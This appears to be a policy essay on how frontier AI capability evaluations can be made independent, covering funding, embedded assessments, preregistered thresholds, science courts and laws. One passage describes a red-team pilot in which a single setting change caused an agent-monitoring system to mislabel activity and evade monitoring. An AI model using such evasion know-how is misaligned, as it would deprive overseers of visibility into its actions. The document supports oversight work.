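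Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but free credits from a technology provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. Across twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the resources to run it never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues judged independence from project documents, and they measured what the evaluators were free to do, not whether their findings were wrong.

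The donors may also have interests of their own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent AI evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay for supposedly independent evaluators. Staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who heads the evaluator Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that directs donors' money. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies.

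He applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Many people probably would, and that matters for an evaluator whose readers must trust evidence they can't see. But his network shows only that connections exist, not that they biased the results, and the direction of any bias isn't obvious. Investors in AI companies gain from reassuring findings, whereas donors who fear an AI catastrophe may be more willing to believe alarming ones. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers knew which result each factory wanted and could measure how far the reports were biased towards it.

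Researchers could run a comparable check for AI by giving evaluators with different funders the same model and the same access, then seeing whether their verdicts differed consistently by funder. Until someone does this, it seems sensible not to rely on evaluators who all have the same donors, since they may share a bias.

### Pooled fees and government money

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

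This proposal is the closest to the reform in Gujarat, because the company neither picks the evaluator nor pays it directly. But the experiment doesn't fully test the proposal, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the factories had no contributions to withhold. If AI companies could stop contributing after a bad report, the fund's managers might learn to choose lenient evaluators. Compulsory contributions would reduce this risk, as would giving the companies no say in appointing the managers. Koivula and Tlaie would limit the role of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, to starting the fund.

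Random assignment would be harder too. Dozens of firms could measure pollution in Gujarat, but few organisations can test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. A random draw might pick an evaluator with no conflict of interest but too little skill. The fund could instead draw from a short list of qualified teams and pay another team to recheck some of the results. Koivula and Tlaie call for the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the work, but they don't propose unannounced rechecks or a bonus for accuracy, which made up half of the package that worked in Gujarat.

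Rotating auditors offers little reassurance by itself. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could work for a factory, but the false reports continued. A firm that had to leave one client still wanted a reputation for leniency to attract the next.

Licensing evaluators has the same weakness. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that the government license independent organisations to check AI companies, and the idea has already reached legislation in several American states. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". The Gujarat auditors show that this could happen even with oversight, since they had government certificates that they could lose for filing false reports. A licence is more likely to help if the government also rechecks the work and actually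 punishes false reports, or stops companies from choosing their own evaluators.

Governments could pay evaluators directly, as Britain does with UK AISI. Evaluators would then not depend on developers for fees and, if the law guaranteed access to models, would not have to fear losing that access. Officials may still have reasons to please a powerful industry or avoid a costly dispute, so someone would need to recheck government evaluators' work too. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors in 1996 because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing.

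## Proposed designs for outside review of frontier models

Even an independent reviewer of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, needs to know what to examine, how to settle a dispute with the developer and what to publish. Proposed answers range from having evaluators work inside the company to making the company argue with its critics in front of judges.

### Evaluators inside the company

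In an embedded assessment, outsiders get roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work, usually in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work there continuously, using internal systems, reading documents and interviewing staff. The company would grant their requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and it would have to tell them that reason.

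The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could check the draft for factual errors and redact sensitive information, but it couldn't remove findings just because they were unfavourable. It would then publish a response saying which recommendations it accepted. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, in the worst cases, eventually to the government. Nobody outside the company would routinely rule on factual disputes, so readers would have to compare the report and the response themselves.

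For capability evaluation, embedding outside evaluators at the developer would help most with mistakes that a report doesn't reveal. Staff may already be using a stronger version of the model than the one in the system card, or may know a harness that brings out more ability than the official test did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release, which is too late to catch dangers that arise during development.

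The evidence so far comes from two short pilots. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The other pilot was METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had six days on site and couldn't query the model involved. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

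Neither pilot reviewed a conclusion about a model's capabilities. Charnock and colleagues also focus on other subjects, mainly how companies monitor and restrict the AI they use internally. The pilots show that access can reveal hidden faults, but no one has yet tested whether it makes conclusions about capabilities more accurate.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

The chief executives of both companies promised employee-like access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company has begun giving METR this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of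 the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier would see less but could still publish without Anthropic's approval, while those in the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. The reviewer of one of the most dangerous capabilities therefore has the weakest right to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after this review.

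OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes narrower agreements, made in November. Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff the company hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company also approves each member of an assessor's team.

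These restrictions would matter little to someone rerunning a test but more to someone looking for results the company left out, because that search often depends on an employee saying where to look.

Two of OpenAI's projects could be useful templates for reviewing capabilities. Transluce is judging the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception, and a team could examine a company's biology tests in the same way. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, then report the result publicly. "This model is below the High level in biology" is such a claim, and stating it in advance would give critics a fixed claim to test.

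*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw. But if assessors find that a model is more capable than OpenAI said, the public might not find out until after the release.

### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state how much the auditor had to take on trust, using four AI Assurance Levels:

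| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of one system, relying heavily on information from the company | A baseline for frontier AI, matching the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | The risks of the company as a whole, with more private evidence and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | More than at AAL-2, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Research and pilots, as it is not yet feasible |
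| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Research and pilots, as it is not yet feasible |

The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they changed. For instance, a finding from tests without web access would lapse once the company gave the model a browser.

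The levels could keep readers from trusting a superficial audit too much, and audits at the higher levels could expose concealment. The levels would help less with honest mistakes, since even an AAL-4 auditor might not know how to elicit more capability from a model than the company did. Nobody has yet compared audits of the same model at different levels, so it is unclear how much accuracy each level adds.

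AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. An evaluator can compare a company's offer with the standard before accepting the work, and readers can discount a report if the terms fell short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock and colleagues, quotes AEF-1's requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" and points out that the standard doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. An evaluator and a company could therefore disagree about whether a biology test needs fine-tuning, and both could claim to meet the standard. AEF-1 is best suited to preventing errors from rushed or badly restricted tests, and it doesn't provide a way to settle disagreements about the results.

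### Thresholds registered before testing

A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that gives the verdict it wants. To prevent this, the developer could write down, before testing begins, the test, the scoring rule, the elicitation budget and the score that would count as dangerous. It would give the document to a third party or publish a hash of it, so that any later change would be obvious. After the test, it would publish as much of the document as is safe and explain any departures from it. If the developer keeps the document to itself, outsiders can't check which threshold it chose or when, as with the thresholds OpenAI said it had registered internally for gpt-oss.

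The best evidence for registering outcomes in advance comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later did, after registration of that outcome became mandatory. Other practices may have changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

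AI tests become outdated quickly and many contain faulty questions, so developers would need to be able to amend a registered plan, as long as they published the reason and the date. Registration can't show that 50% was a sensible threshold.

### Written exchange and protection for uninvited critics

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest existing example of a written exchange between developer and reviewer. The reviewer asks questions, sends the developer a draft list of disagreements, considers the replies and publishes a review. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it also drew on a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what the exchange changed. It also promised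 another update if Anthropic's final corrections materially changed its opinion.

The method is good at finding factual errors and misunderstandings, such as the survey answer that Anthropic had wrongly counted as negative. But it relies on the developer's answers. In its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR asked the company to confirm several assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, but could not publish the responses. In a stronger version, every question would be published and marked as answered, answered confidentially or refused.

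All these designs require the company's cooperation. Safe harbours would also help researchers the company never invited. These researchers could test the released model, report any dangerous finding to the company, wait for an agreed period and then publish without risking a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. Brundage and colleagues would limit this protection to people who follow established good practice, and would design it to avoid leaving a gap in legal liability.

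A safe harbour could help outsiders refute a false claim that a released model can't do something, because one genuine demonstration is enough. It wouldn't help with an unreleased model, and it wouldn't help show that a developer had exaggerated a danger, because an outsider's failed attempt proves little. The attack on the encryption scheme SIKE shows that uninvited critics can be valuable, but those critics could study the full design, while a customer sees only a model's outputs.

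### The science court

The clearest adversarial design is what later became known as the science court. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed it in the journal *Science* in 1967 as an institution for judging the scientific part of political disputes. He worried that the experts who advised the government on a project often also wanted it to go ahead, so he proposed separating the people who argue from the people who judge, and the scientific questions from the political ones.

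A government task force led by Kantrowitz designed a procedure in 1976. Advocates for each side would list the factual claims that mattered to their case, and their opponents would accept or challenge each one. Claims that both sides accepted would stand. For the rest, a mediator would look for wording that both sides could accept, and any remaining disputes would go to a hearing with cross-examination. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the evidence but had not already taken a side. They would publish findings of fact, including where the evidence was too weak for an answer, and make no policy recommendations.

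This procedure would suit many disputes about AI capabilities. A critic might claim that a model solves half the questions on a test when given ten times as many tokens, and the developer might reply that some of those answers had leaked. Both claims are narrow enough for judges to check. The procedure requires an advocate on each side, which could have limited the one-sided errors of Team B, the panel that challenged the CIA.

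The science court had many critics. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued that disputes about technology are usually about values, such as who should bear a risk, so a ruling on the facts would seldom settle them. Barry Casper, a physicist, thought the court would draw attention from political choices to technical questions. Others objected that a courtroom rewards winning rather than finding the truth, and that an official finding might give uncertain evidence more authority than it deserves.

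Nelkin's objection applies to parts of a capability review. Judges could decide how many questions a model answered correctly, but whether it gives a novice "meaningful help" depends partly on how much extra risk society will accept. Registering a threshold in advance would let people debate that choice openly at an earlier stage. The objection about courtroom tactics is harder to answer, though judges who can order another test need to rely less on the more persuasive speaker.

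Nobody seems to have held a full science court, so there is no track record for judging how accurate its findings would be. In the late 1970s, the governor of Minnesota proposed one to examine the health effects of a power line that local farmers opposed, but the two sides never agreed on the terms. This suggests that AI companies and their critics should agree on the rules before a dispute over a particular model begins.

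### Expert panels on the climate model

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988, tries to state what scientists agree on. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists selects authors with varied backgrounds. The authors discuss the evidence repeatedly and seek reasoned agreement instead of voting. If they can't agree, they use standard terms for degrees of likelihood, describe the competing interpretations and record dissent. Outside experts review the drafts in several rounds, and the reports are public.

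Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to try a similar process for AI policy. He regards the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which 96 experts wrote, as the best existing summary of the evidence, but thinks forming a consensus is a separate task. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI that draws on the IPCC.

A standing panel would be too slow to review individual models. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, and AI developers often replace a model within months. The panel could instead examine assumptions that many evaluations share, such as the assumption that a lack of laboratory skill is what stops most people from making a biological weapon. The IPCC's influence on climate treaties shows that governments will listen to such a panel, but it isn't evidence that the panel would judge AI capabilities accurately.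 However, the IPCC's practice of recording dissent fits the advice from research on structured deliberation not to force a consensus.

### What laws and pledges require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed requirements. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose the most serious risks. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a suitable evaluator.

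The code calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues say could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Outside evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office, which can question the company. The public gets summaries where needed to manage the risk. The code also has a safe harbour for evaluators who study a model after its release. Companies must not take legal action against evaluators who follow its conditions, and normally can't delay these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

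Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties. They must also hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" with that part of the law, as Charnock and colleagues quote it. An auditor could correctly find that a company had complied even if weak elicitation had made its biology scores too low.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. If developers could choose among certifiers, they might prefer a lenient one, as many factories in Gujarat seem to have done with auditors. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires,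 and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Critics could use it to challenge a bad auditor, but it would not give them access to the model or a right to an answer from its developer. SB 53, a California law, already requires developers to send a state office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies "pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. Anthropic also cited the accord when it announced METR's access, so two quite different sets of terms now count as following the same pledge.

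None of these texts creates anything like a science court, where a developer must answer a critic before a neutral judge. Voluntary review also puts cooperative companies at a disadvantage, because evaluators' records can become evidence against them. Charnock and colleagues mention Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The risk is real for AI companies, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents. Requiring every large developer by law to undergo review would remove the advantage of refusing it.

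### A biology verdict under contested review

Suppose a company tests whether a new model can troubleshoot laboratory work, using 200 questions and a threshold of 50%. As in the earlier example, the model could reach 55%, or 110 correct answers, but nobody knows this yet. A contested review could combine several of the designs above:

| Step | Secret | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company registers its rules | Questions, answers and technical details of the harness | Threshold, scoring rule, number of questions and a hash of the full plan |
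| 2. The company tests the model | Prompts and transcripts | Score, refusals, token limit, number of runs and verdict |
| 3. A pooled fund appoints critics and judges | Personal details from security checks | Names, funders and terms of access |
| 4. The critics retest the model | Prompts, training examples and answers | Score at each stage and the amount of effort |
| 5. The company challenges the critics' result | Wording of the disputed questions | Number of challenges and the general reasons |
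| 6. The judges rule | An annex on the disputed questions | Findings, reasons and dissents |
| 7. The company decides what to do | Details that would help someone defeat the safeguards | The decision and a reply to each finding |

Under the registered rule, the company may call the model "below High" only if the whole 95% confidence interval of the best verified score is under 50%. The model answers 70 questions correctly in the company's test, a score of 35% with an interval of about 28% to 42%. The company announces that the model is below the threshold.

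The fund appoints one team to argue that the model is more dangerous than the company concluded, while the company defends its verdict. Three scientists from neighbouring fields act as judges. The critics and judges have passed security checks, and each privately writes down an estimate of the chance that the verdict is wrong before reading anyone else's opinion.

The critics get the test logs, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and permission to fine-tune it. They find that the company marked refusals as wrong answers. Without refusals, the model answers 82 questions correctly (41%), and the company accepts this correction. The verdict still stands, because the upper end of the interval is about 48%. The critics then fine-tune the model on other laboratory problems and allow it ten times as many tokens, which raises the score to 112 (56%).

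Now the company has a reason to look for mistakes. It argues that the grader was too generous on six of the critics' answers. The judges read those answers in a secure room, accept two of the challenges and reject four. The final score is 110 out of 200, or 55%, with an interval of about 48% to 62%.

Without a registered rule, the company could say the result isn't significantly above 50%, while critics could say it isn't significantly below 50%. The rule puts the burden of proof on the company, so the "below High" claim fails. Outsiders can check this from the published numbers without seeing any of the biology questions.

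The company might also object that customers can't fine-tune this model. The judges would treat that as a separate question, because the 55% figure describes what the model can do, not how many attackers could get it to do so. If the judges agreed on the capability but gave different probabilities that it would help a novice, they would publish each probability with its reasons. Anyone could then challenge the reasoning, including the assumption that a lack of laboratory skill is what holds novices back. Only an argument that required naming a pathogen or describing a working method would have to go to the judges privately.

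The judges' findings don't decide whether the company may release the model, but the company has to apply the safeguards it promised for the High level or explain publicly why it won't. A regulator could enforce this if the law gave it the power. The review should be quick because it is most useful before release. METR's speed in drafting its first list of disagreements with Anthropic suggests a few weeks might be enough if contracts and security checks were already in place.

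Six months later, the fund pays a new team to test the model on fresh questions with the best methods then available. The fund compares the result with the probabilities the critics and judges wrote down at the start, and uses their track records when it chooses people for the next review.
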